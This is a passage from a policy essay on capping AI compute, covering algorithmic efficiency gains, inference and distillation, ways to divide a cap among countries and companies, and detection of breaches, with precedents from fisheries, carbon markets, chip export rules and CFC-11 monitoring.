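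Governments might have introduced catch shares mostly where fish were already doing well. To allow for this, Costello and colleagues compared fisheries in the same ecosystems or with related species, and looked at changes within each fishery. The benefit remained in these comparisons. Among fisheries without catch shares, the proportion that had collapsed rose by about half a percentage point a year, and each year under catch shares roughly cancelled that increase. They estimated that if all fisheries had switched to catch shares in 1970, only 9% would have been collapsed in 2003.

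The study has two weaknesses as evidence for output controls. It measures collapse by the catch, so a fishery can look as if it has run out of fish when its regulator has drastically cut the quota to let them recover. Costello and colleagues say a measure based on the stock would be better, but no global database of stocks existed. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the quota. A catch-share fishery has a scientifically determined total catch and secure shares in it, while the other group includes both fisheries with an undivided quota and fisheries with none. Competent government may also explain some of the difference, since catch shares were concentrated in a few places such as Iceland, New Zealand and Alaska.

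### Compute is the boats

Developers use compute to produce capable models, which other people may then use in harmful ways. A compute cap is therefore an input control, two steps away from the harm. The blue whale quota, despite its faults, applied directly to the number of whales killed.

The equivalent of fishing power is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model with a third of the FLOP, each FLOP counts as three. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows each year by a factor of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from larger investment and 3 from better algorithms. The combined factor is about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10. A fixed cap on total physical FLOP would stop the growth from hardware and investment, but better algorithms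 would still triple effective compute every year.

Estimates of the algorithmic part differ widely. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from 231 language models, that the training compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the uncertainty in the halving time as 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar range of 2-fold to 6-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about 3-fold by tracking the price of running models that reach a given test score and removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. Its agreement with the 2024 estimate is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 2024 estimate measures training compute and this one measures the price of using a model.

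At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute. Some of those models may have learned from the answers of larger ones, whose compute the calculation leaves out. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds gains of about 1.6-fold a year when data quantity and model size stay the same. That leaves out better data, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts as part of the same trend. Epoch AI thinks the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more.

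For a cap, the differences compound. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a frozen cap allows g³ times as much effective compute after three years. To hold effective compute constant, the regulator has to cut physical compute to 1 ÷ g³ of its original level:

| Annual gain | Where the figure comes from | Effective compute after three years of a frozen cap | Physical compute that would keep it constant |
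|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02-fold | Fishing boats | 1.06 times | 94% |
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 4.1 times | 24% |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 27 times | 3.7% |
| 6-fold | Upper end in *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 216 times | 0.5% |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 216,000 times | 0.0005% |

If efficiency tripled every year, a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP a year would after three years allow as much effective compute as 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP did when the cap was set. To prevent that, a regulator would have to lower the cap to 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by then. Effective compute would double in less than eight months at this rate, while fishing power takes 35 years to double.

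Chips also improve in ways that a FLOP count does not measure. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the compute behind it had grown only 2.6-fold. Each unit of counted compute could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### Does a cap slow algorithmic progress as well?

The 27-fold figure assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate after compute stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. The researchers started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then took a small modern model, removed its improvements one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same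 score. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other research that the rest added less than another tenfold. Together, these explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, compared with the estimated 22,000-fold gain.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training models of increasing size. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, had replaced an older design called the LSTM. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much, and the trend implied about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. The Transformer's advantage grew because developers kept training bigger models, but someone looking only at the totals could mistake that growth for a series of new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer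 and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If efficiency gains depend on larger training runs, a cap that kept those runs from growing would also slow improvements in efficiency. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that past gains would have been much smaller without more compute. Slower gains would make it less likely that someone with a small, unmonitored cluster could soon match today's largest models.

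But the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so the result for large models is an extrapolation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates an annual gain of roughly four- to eightfold, with wide margins of error, but it assumes the gain is the same at every scale because there were too few data to test this. A cap on total compute alone also wouldn't keep individual runs from growing. Even at the lowest estimate, 1.6-fold a year, effective compute would quadruple in three years.

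### Inference and distillation

Developers can also shift compute between training and inference. A model often gives better answers if it runs for longer, as "reasoning" models do when they work through a problem before replying. A cap on total compute counts this extra inference, which a cap on training alone would miss, but companies can then reduce the compute they need for inference by training more. Villalobos and Atkinson, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that a company can cut inference compute about tenfold by increasing training compute by a factor of 10 to 100.

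Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP a year for training and 10²⁸ for inference. If ten times as much training compute gives it a model that needs a tenth as much compute per request, it can serve the same requests with 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁷ for inference. Its total falls from 1.01 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁷. Under a cap at its old total, it could serve about nine times as many requests. If the same saving took a hundred times as much training compute, the company would gain nothing, because training alone would use 10²⁸ FLOP, almost the whole cap.

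A cap on inference compute meant to limit job losses would weaken too. *The Price of Progress* reports that the price of a given level of performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Better algorithms account for only about a threefold drop, so a fixed amount of inference compute could do about three times as much work each year.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, further weakens the link between compute and capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left distilled models out of its data in order to relate a model's capability to the compute of its final training run. A company could train a very large model before a cap took effect and then distil it for years, and only the distillation, which uses little compute, would count towards the annual total. Aguirre's accounting, which adds the large model's training compute to the small one's, would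 catch this under a limit on each model, but not under a limit on each year's compute. Companies can also distil models from other countries. Lifland and colleagues expect slower progress in the United States to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil from.

### Caps that fall

One remedy is to lower the cap on a fixed schedule. Legislators and treaty negotiators know how to write such schedules, and those in the Montreal Protocol eventually reached zero for most uses. But the chemical industry had substitutes, whereas a compute cap that offset threefold annual efficiency gains would require companies to leave more than 96% of their original capacity unused after three years.

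The regulator would also have to forecast the rate correctly. If it cut the cap by two-thirds each year and the true annual gain was only 1.6-fold, effective compute would fall to 15% of its starting level in three years, a much harsher limit than agreed. If the true annual gain was tenfold, effective compute would grow 37-fold over the same period.

A ceiling on training runs has to fall for the same reason. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at their strict threshold will become more capable over time, "potentially much more", and would let the parties change the threshold. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, people can train one on smaller clusters, until monitoring them all becomes impossible. If efficiency improved threefold a year at every scale, a run just below 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval under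 Scher and colleagues' agreement, could match one at the strict threshold of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Catching up would take longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right about small models.

### Caps tied to measured capability

A cap could instead respond to what models can do. The mackerel rule works in this way, since the permitted fishing rate falls automatically when the stock drops below a set level. For compute, the simplest version would be:

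this year's cap = first year's cap ÷ measured gain in efficiency since then

To apply it, a regulator would need to know the capability and training compute of each important model. Public data are nowhere near good enough. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled records on 62 systems and found estimates of training compute for only 8 of the 27 closed ones (those whose developers keep the model private), and for none of the closed models released in 2026. Companies would have to report the figures to the regulator, including those for models they use only internally.

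Capability is harder to measure than compute. Lifland and colleagues would keep some of the tests in their index private, so that companies can't train for them, and give evaluators access to unreleased models. A company under an indexed cap would have a strong incentive to score badly on those tests, since low scores would raise the limit for everyone. The measured efficiency gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that progress can look exponential against one older method and be zero against another, so the law would have to name the method used as the baseline.

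The mackerel governments' draft long-term strategy illustrates the risk of smoothing such a formula. To spare the industry sudden changes, it keeps each year's quota between 20% below and 25% above the previous one, unless the stock is too low. If a compute cap could fall by at most 20% a year while efficiency tripled, effective compute would still grow 2.4-fold annually. The governments also asked ICES to test what would happen if catches were consistently 10, 20 or 30% above the advice. An AI regulator should run the same kind of test on a cap before adopting it, because governments may well exceed the formula's limits, as they have exceeded ICES's advice.

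### Limits on research

Slowing algorithmic progress would address the cause of the limit's weakening. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months, and rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Inspectors can't remove a better method once people know it. Scher and colleagues would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes their agreement harder to verify, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect such research.

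Barnett considers enforcement difficult but not hopeless. The number of people who can advance the frontier is fairly small, so other governments might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. But researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and states may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors. Interviews would achieve little if AI systems did most of the research. The ban would also block some useful work, such as more efficient algorithms that reduce the electricity a chatbot needs.

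A limit on research compute avoids having to judge ideas, but it may be a weak brake. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI restraint, progress follows this rule:

pace of progress = research productivity × √(research compute)

In the model, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace and cutting it to a quarter only halves it. Research productivity also rises tenfold between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms the top human experts in every scientific field. Over that period, the pace would rise tenfold even if research compute were frozen. To hold the pace steady, a regulator would have to cut research compute to 1% of its starting level, because a hundredfold cut slows the pace only tenfold. The square-root relationship and the tenfold rise are assumptions, not measurements,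 but they show how a fixed cap on research compute could fail even if every company obeyed it.

### Limiting the result

An output control, which limits the harm itself, would not weaken as technology improved. If a law limited the number of jobs lost to AI, a better algorithm would let companies reach the limit with less compute, but the limit would stay the same. However, the regulator would need a measure of the harm, and most diffuse harms other than electricity use have no such measure.

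Lifland and colleagues' proposal to limit each company's existential risk comes closest to an output control on AI. Independent assessors would estimate the risk, and a company could lower its estimate by choosing a safer algorithm, even one that was ten times less efficient. Under a compute cap, the same choice would reduce the company's effective compute by nine-tenths. Lifland and colleagues concede that risk assessment is subjective, which makes the scheme more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. Their measure also covers only catastrophe, not unemployment or lost influence.

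## Dividing the total among countries and companies

A cap on the total leaves open how much each country or company may use. Governments that can't agree on shares may raise the total until everyone is satisfied, as the mackerel countries did. How governments divide an AI cap could therefore determine whether the total stays low enough to be useful.

### Four ways to divide a cap

The simplest method is grandfathering, which gives each participant allowances in proportion to its past use. A population rule gives every country the same amount per person. An auction sells the allowances to the highest bidders. A benchmark gives each participant the amount an efficient producer would need for the same output, so a wasteful producer receives less than it currently uses.

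Suppose countries A and B agree to limit their combined total to 10 million H100-equivalents. A has 50 million people and 9 million chips, which process 6 billion requests a day. B has 450 million people and 3 million chips, which process 4 billion requests a day. The benchmark is a million chips for every billion daily requests. If allowances cost $5,000 per chip per year, A's companies want 8.5 million of them and B's want 1.5 million.

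| Rule | A's allowances | B's allowances | Yearly payment from A to B if they trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 7.5 million | 2.5 million | $5 billion |
| Benchmark | 6 million | 4 million | $12.5 billion |
| Population | 1 million | 9 million | $37.5 billion |
| Auction | 8.5 million | 1.5 million | None, but the auction raises $50 billion |

Depending on the rule, A's share ranges from 10% to 85% of the total. Yet if the two countries trade freely, A ends up with 8.5 million chips under every rule, because its companies buy whatever they lack. The initial division then determines only who pays. An auction can have the same result as the population rule. If the two governments shared the $50 billion in auction revenue equally among all 500 million people, A would pay $42.5 billion and get $5 billion back, a net cost of $37.5 billion.

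Countries that see each other as military rivals might refuse to trade allowances at any price. In that case the initial division would be final, and governments would bargain much harder over it.

### Europe's carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System shows the risk of dividing a cap before governments have good data. Power stations and factories must hand in one allowance for each tonne of CO₂ they emit. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, each national government drew up its own plan and gave away at least 95% of its allowances. Governments had no verified records of what each plant emitted, so they relied heavily on figures and forecasts from the companies, which had an incentive to forecast high.

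The first verified emissions figures, published in the spring of 2006, showed that companies had more allowances than they needed. Within weeks, the price fell from about €30 to less than half that. By the end of 2007 an allowance cost a few cents, because companies couldn't save leftover allowances for the next phase. Ellerman and Buchner, in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (2008), found that emissions in the first two years were only about 3% below the number of allowances. They warned that a surplus doesn't prove governments were too generous, since some companies had cut their emissions. But even a small surplus can make the price collapse, because nobody needs to buy.

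Free allowances also brought power companies large profits. A company that burned coal used up allowances it could have sold, so it added their value to its electricity prices even though it had paid nothing for them. *CO₂ Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that German and Dutch generators passed on 60 to 100% of that value. Cloud companies with free compute allowances could raise their prices in the same way.

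The second phase brought another surplus, mainly because the 2008 financial crisis cut industrial output and companies could use cheap credits from abroad. By 2013 they held about 2 billion spare allowances, roughly a year's worth of emissions, and the price had dropped below €5. The EU then replaced the national plans with a single cap and made most power companies buy their allowances at auction. Since 2019, a reserve has withheld allowances from auction whenever too many are in circulation. The cap now falls more than twice as fast as it did in the 2010s, and the price briefly passed €100 in 2023.

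Emissions from power stations and factories in the EU's emissions trading system fell by 5% in 2024, to about half their 2005 level, according to European Commission figures from April 2025. Cheaper wind and solar power explain part of that fall. In *The European Union Emissions Trading System Reduced CO₂ Emissions Despite Low Prices*, Bayer and Aklin (2020) estimated what emissions would have been without the market, and found that it had saved about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of total emissions. That saving is modest, but the carbon price was low for most of those years. Companies may have cut emissions anyway because they expected the price to rise.

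An AI regulator would start much as the EU did, with company forecasts and few verified records, so it should collect a year or two of audited figures before it gives anyone an allowance. It should also make compute allowances expire quickly, even though their price would then be less stable. European companies can now save carbon allowances for later years, which steadies the price and does little harm, since a tonne of CO₂ has much the same effect whenever a company emits it. But because algorithms keep improving, a compute allowance saved for three years would support far more AI work than it would have when the regulator issued it.

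### Surplus allowances under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 made a similar mistake on a larger scale. It set emission limits for most industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012 as a percentage of their 1990 emissions, and let them trade unused allowances. Russia and Ukraine could emit as much as in 1990, but their heavy industry had collapsed along with the Soviet Union. By the time the limits applied, Russia's emissions were about a third below their 1990 level and Ukraine's were down by more than half. Critics called the spare allowances "hot air" because they came from the earlier economic collapse and not from any effort to protect the climate.

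Trading allowances that the seller would not have used raises total emissions. Suppose two countries each have 100 allowances, each covering one tonne. The seller will emit 65 tonnes whatever happens, and the buyer would like to emit 120. Without trade, the buyer has to stop at 100, and the total is 165 tonnes. If the buyer purchases 20 of the seller's spare allowances, the total rises to 185 tonnes, and both countries still comply.

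By the end of 2012, countries held surplus allowances for about 13 billion tonnes of emissions. The EU, Japan and several other likely buyers then promised not to buy allowances left over from the first period. But some of the surplus had already reached the market as credits for projects meant to cut emissions. Russia and Ukraine could convert allowances into these credits, and they had so many to spare that they had little reason to check that the cuts were real. In *Has Joint Implementation Reduced GHG Emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) concluded that about three-quarters of the credits probably did not represent additional cuts. They estimated that the credits had let emissions rise by about 600 million tonnes, much of that in Europe's carbon market.

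A compute baseline is dangerous if it includes chips nobody would have used anyway. A company that had abandoned frontier research could receive a large allowance for its old training runs and sell it to a company that was expanding. Allocating by population would also give many countries far more allowances than they could use at first. Selling spare allowances does no damage if the overall total is tight, as in the example of A and B, which had to cut their combined 12 million chips to 10 million, but every sale adds to the harm if the total is loose.

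### The US ceilings on chip exports

The nearest legal precedent for dividing compute among countries is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the US government issued in January 2025. For national security reasons, the government wanted to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and allied countries and to stop China from getting American chips through other countries.

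The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The text of the regulation, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gives the limits in TPP. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) translates most of them into advanced chips of the time:

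| Who | Limit | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | None on sales to them | Unlimited |
| Each other country, except China and others under US arms embargoes | 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000, or up to 100,000 if its government made a deal with the US |
| Each approved company, in each country where it had approval | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
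| Each small buyer | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 a year |

A further set of limits applied to trusted companies from the United States and its close allies, such as the large American cloud providers. These companies could place at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and at most 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Because the limits were percentages, a company could place more computing power abroad as its total grew.

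The country ceiling was an aggregate cap in form, but most of the large buyers fell outside it. It limited a country's installed stock of chips, counted from the start of 2025, and officials would refuse further licences once the country reached it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that controls such exports, didn't count chips for approved and trusted companies towards the total, or purchases by small buyers (*Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). A country with three approved companies could therefore have had 960,000 chips by 2027 on top of its 50,000. Thirty small buyers could together have acquired 51,000 in a single year, more than the country's ceiling.

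The framework also set no limit on the United States or its allies, so it divided access to chips without capping the world total.

It divided the total crudely among the remaining countries. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same ceiling as Malta, which has about half a million. The list of allies included ten members of the European Union and left out the other seventeen, among them Poland and Portugal, although companies in the EU operate in a single market. A government outside the list could reasonably object to a limit that its neighbour didn't have.

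Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised a more strategic objection in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). Egan called the caps unprecedented and warned that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage other countries to build supply chains beyond US control. Chips from those supply chains would fall outside any US cap. A country that sells most of the world's AI chips can dictate who gets them for a while, but each time it does so, it gives its customers a reason to look for another supplier.

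In May 2025, as the 120-day period for complying with most of the rule was ending, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) notes protests from industry and from US partners and allies but does not attribute the decision to any single motive. BIS formally rescinded most of the framework only on 19 November 2026. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), the investment writer Michael Gayed welcomed the repeal, calling the framework an unworkable system of global rationing. The ceilings never took full effect, so nobody knows whether they would have held. Their quick abandonment does suggest that a division one country imposes on more than a hundred others will have difficulty surviving a change of government.

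The United States has since tried a different kind of ratio. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made possible some sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Exporters had to certify that total shipments of a product to China and Macau would not exceed 50% of those to American customers. The rule didn't require agreement on an absolute number, which may be why it was easier to adopt, but like any share cap, it can't limit the total.

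### Singapore's competition for data-centre capacity

Singapore has divided a domestic cap by judging applicants against one another. The government paused approvals for new data centres in 2019 because land and power were scarce. Data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020. When the government ended the pause in 2022, it offered up to 60 megawatts of new capacity and invited companies to compete for it.

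Applicants had to meet a demanding energy-efficiency standard, using at most 30 watts for cooling and other overheads for every 100 that reached the computers. Officials also considered what each project would add to the economy. The government received more than 20 proposals and in 2023 chose four, from Microsoft, Equinix, GDS and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance. Together they received about 80 megawatts, a third more than the amount on offer. The following year the government announced plans for at least another 300 megawatts.

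A competition lets a government reward qualities that an auction ignores. An AI regulator could favour medical research, for example, or companies with good safety records. However, officials have to make judgements that losing applicants can't easily check, and large companies can afford better applications. All four winning bids in Singapore came from big international firms. The government also raised the total at the first opportunity. Governments tend to do this when a small increase would satisfy one more applicant. An AI regulator could resist that pressure better if one body set the total and another chose the winners.

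### Dividing compute between the United States and China

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, needs the United States and China to accept limits on their stocks of chips. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States has 80% of the world's compute before the deal, China has 8% and everyone else has 12%. By 2040 the split is 35%, 20% and 45%. If those two countries had to share 10 million chips, the main rules would give them the following amounts:

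| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings before the deal | 9.1 million | 0.9 million |
| Population | 1.9 million | 8.1 million |
| Plan A's proportions in 2040 | 6.4 million | 3.6 million |

China could hardly accept the first rule, because it would make a tenfold American lead permanent. That lead exists partly because the United States has restricted chip sales to China. The population rule would be just as unacceptable to the United States, since American companies would have to give up nearly four-fifths of their chips while China's stock grew ninefold. It would also entitle India to slightly more than China, which neither China nor the United States is likely to want.

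Robots would make the bargaining harder still. China has several times as many factory robots as the United States and about four times as many people, so dividing robots by existing stock or by population would favour China. American negotiators would need a third principle, such as the size of the economy, and would have to explain why it should apply to robots but not to chips.

Plan A's compromise is easier to accept than it looks because total compute grows so much. Forethought calculates that it increases about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The American share falls from 80% to 35%, but the United States still ends up with more than 4,000 times the compute it had before, because the total is about 10,000 times as large. Nobody has to switch off existing chips. Under a frozen total, the United States would have to give up a chip for every one that China gained. The tight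 caps that would do most to limit job losses are therefore also the hardest to divide.

Even with that growth, Forethought worries about how much the plan would strengthen China, which would nearly catch up in compute and gain access to American algorithms. If the deal then broke down, China would be much better placed to win a race to superintelligence. Forethought doesn't consider this decisive, because it thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more. But it would prefer a version that did more to preserve the present balance, which a Chinese negotiator would presumably see as a reason to refuse.

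The split also affects each side's incentive to enforce the deal. Plan A relies on each side's ability to destroy the other's data centres if it cheats. Both would keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what they had before the deal. After such a strike, the American advantage over China would rise from less than two to one back to ten to one, so China would lose most of its relative gains by punishing a violation.

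### Who could afford the allowances

A country faces the same choice when it divides its allowances among companies. Grandfathering would favour those that already have the most chips and leave newcomers to buy allowances from their competitors. An auction would charge everyone the same price per chip. At $5,000 per chip per year, a university with 1,000 chips would pay $5 million a year and a cloud company with a million chips would pay $5 billion. The cloud company could recover much of that from its customers, whereas the university would probably have to drop other projects.

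A large company might also buy allowances it doesn't need, to keep them from its rivals. Robert Hahn showed in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984) that when one company can influence the price of permits, the initial division affects who ends up using them and how much the scheme costs. The result in the example of A and B then no longer holds. Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary Manipulation of Markets for Pollution Rights*, extended the argument to companies that buy up permits to raise their competitors' costs. This would be difficult in Europe's carbon market, which covers around 10,000 power stations and factories in many different industries. It would be easier in frontier AI, where a handful of companies compete directly and own a large part of the chips.

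Fisheries with catch shares face a similar risk, and some limit how much of the quota one owner can hold. A compute market could do the same, for instance by barring any company from holding more than 20% of the allowances. It could also reserve some allowances for new companies, as the EU does, and make unused ones expire so that hoarding costs money. Exempting small users is simpler, but the American framework shows that the exemption needs its own ceiling.

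These measures might still leave AI more concentrated than it would be without a cap. Someone who fears that a few companies will gain too much power over society should count this against the cap, since concentration is one of the diffuse harms the cap is supposed to limit.

### Does an allowance make harm acceptable?

Some critics object to allowances however fairly a government divides them. In *It's Immoral to Buy the Right to Pollute*, a 1997 newspaper article, the political philosopher Michael Sandel distinguished a fine, which expresses disapproval, from a fee, which is only a price. In his example, a rich hiker who throws a beer can into the Grand Canyon and treats the fine as the cost of convenience does something wrong despite paying. Sandel argued that tradable permits remove the stigma from pollution by turning a fine into a fee, and that they would let rich countries buy their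 way out of a sacrifice everyone ought to share.

Robert Goodin had made a related case in *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (1994). He compared pollution permits to the indulgences that the medieval church sold to reduce the punishment for sins. He argued that a government can't make a wrong right by charging for it, and that it may be selling something it has no right to sell.

Economists replied that making a cut more expensive than necessary does not help the atmosphere. They also pointed out that ordinary regulation comes closer than a market in allowances to treating pollution as an entitlement. A factory with a legal limit of 10 kilograms a day can discharge all 10 for free, while a factory that has to buy allowances pays for every kilogram. This second argument is weaker where the government gives allowances away, as it mostly did in the early years of Europe's market.

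Sandel later conceded in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) that emitting carbon dioxide is unlike littering, because people do it whenever they breathe out and it is wrong only in excess. Using compute is also wrong only in excess, so a permit to run a chip doesn't license a wrong. Some delegated decisions are different. If it is unjust for software to sentence a person to prison, a rule allowing it in 10% of cases permits an injustice in each of those cases, and a ban is the better rule.

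The best-known evidence on whether prices weaken people's sense of obligation comes from day-care centres in Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, followed ten centres for 20 weeks. Six introduced a fine of about $3 for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have seen the fine as a price for extra time, and they didn't go back to feeling guilty once that time was free.

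Paying a community to accept a burden can also backfire. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) asked residents of a Swiss region whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. About 51% said yes, but only about 25% did when the question included compensation. On the other hand, when Ireland introduced a 15-cent charge on plastic bags in 2002, their use fell by more than 90%, and carrying one became embarrassing. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives often crowd out moral motives but sometimes strengthen them, depending on what people take the incentive to mean.

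This evidence applies only loosely to AI companies. A parent who keeps a teacher waiting feels some guilt, whereas a company that buys chips by the hundred thousand already decides largely on price. Crowding out seems more likely among employees, customers and officials, who might stop asking whether a use of AI is a good idea once the company has an allowance for it. Voluntary restraint also achieves less under a binding cap. If one company decides not to automate its call centre and sells the spare allowances, another can use them to automate its own.

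The law can make this worse by letting an allowance largely replace other limits. EU rules on industrial pollution, for example, generally bar regulators from setting a separate limit on a plant's greenhouse gases if the plant is in the carbon market. A compute cap with the same provision could prevent a labour ministry or a court from restricting a harmful use as long as the company stayed within its allowance. The US Clean Air Act has better wording, which describes an allowance for sulphur dioxide as a limited authorisation to emit, states that it is not a property right, and leaves the government free to limit or cancel it. A compute law could add that holding an allowance is no defence against any other rule.

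## Counting the total and detecting breaches

Both the Montreal Protocol and the whaling agreements relied on governments to report their own totals, and some of those reports were badly wrong. Scientists discovered illegal production of CFC-11 within about six years because they could measure the gas in the air. Soviet whalers falsified their catches for decades, and the world learned the scale only when Russian scientists revealed it in the 1990s.

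### Unreported production of CFC-11

Governments had reported almost no new production of CFC-11 since 2006, but the US agency NOAA kept measuring the gas at remote sites such as Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys a known fraction of it each year, so scientists can calculate how much people release:

emissions = amount destroyed during the year + change in the amount in the air

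The air held about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2012, and about 2% of that, or 110,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If the total falls by only 55,000 tonnes in a year, somebody must have released another 55,000.

Old insulating foam leaks CFC-11, so scientists expected some emissions, but these should have declined slowly. Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25%. Leaks from old foam could not easily explain this rise, so someone was probably making CFC-11 again. Air that reached Hawaii with extra CFC-11 also carried other industrial gases, which suggested a source in eastern Asia.

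Rigby and colleagues (2019) narrowed down where the emissions came from in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used measurements from one station in South Korea and one in Japan, along with weather models that traced where the polluted air had been. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. They couldn't locate the rest because large parts of the world have no station close enough.

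The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile reported that 18 Chinese foam companies admitted using CFC-11, and the Chinese authorities began inspecting factories. In a second study in 2021, Montzka and colleagues found that global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to about their 2008–2012 level.

The margin of error was large but hardly mattered, because the treaty allowed almost no production. If the treaty had allowed 50,000 tonnes a year, an estimate that could be wrong by 5,000 tonnes could not have shown whether countries had made 52,000. An AI cap set above zero would have this problem from the start.

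### Soviet whaling reports

The inspectors on factory ships were a weak safeguard because each ship's own government appointed and paid them. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham (2014) compared the Soviet Union's official reports with its secret records and estimated that Soviet fleets killed 534,204 whales between 1948 and 1979 but did not report 178,811 of them, about a third. In the Southern Hemisphere, the Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpbacks when it had killed more than 48,000. The inspectors could hardly have missed this, but they worked for a government whose economic plan rewarded bigger catches.

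In the early 1960s, people in Australia and New Zealand, where whalers worked from shore, noticed that humpbacks had almost disappeared from the surrounding waters. But they couldn't tell from the shortage who had killed the whales. From 1972, whaling countries placed observers on one another's ships, and the large-scale falsification mostly stopped.

An AI cap needs at least one measurement that the companies and governments under the cap don't control. Running a chip releases nothing distinctive into the air, so the evidence has to come from the companies that make and sell chips and from the electricity that chips use.

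### Estimating the world's stock of AI chips

The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known estimates of total AI compute. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the combined computing power of the AI chips the group tracks at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to 8 January 2026 and adds that the chips need over 10 gigawatts of power.

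Chip companies mostly don't publish how many units they sell. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI starts from the revenue in their financial reports and divides it among chip models. If a company earns $30 billion from a chip that sells for about $30,000, it has sold about a million. If the average price was actually $25,000, it has sold 1.2 million, so a modest error in the price leads to a 20% difference in the count. The revenue figures are fairly reliable, because investors depend on them and misstating them is illegal.

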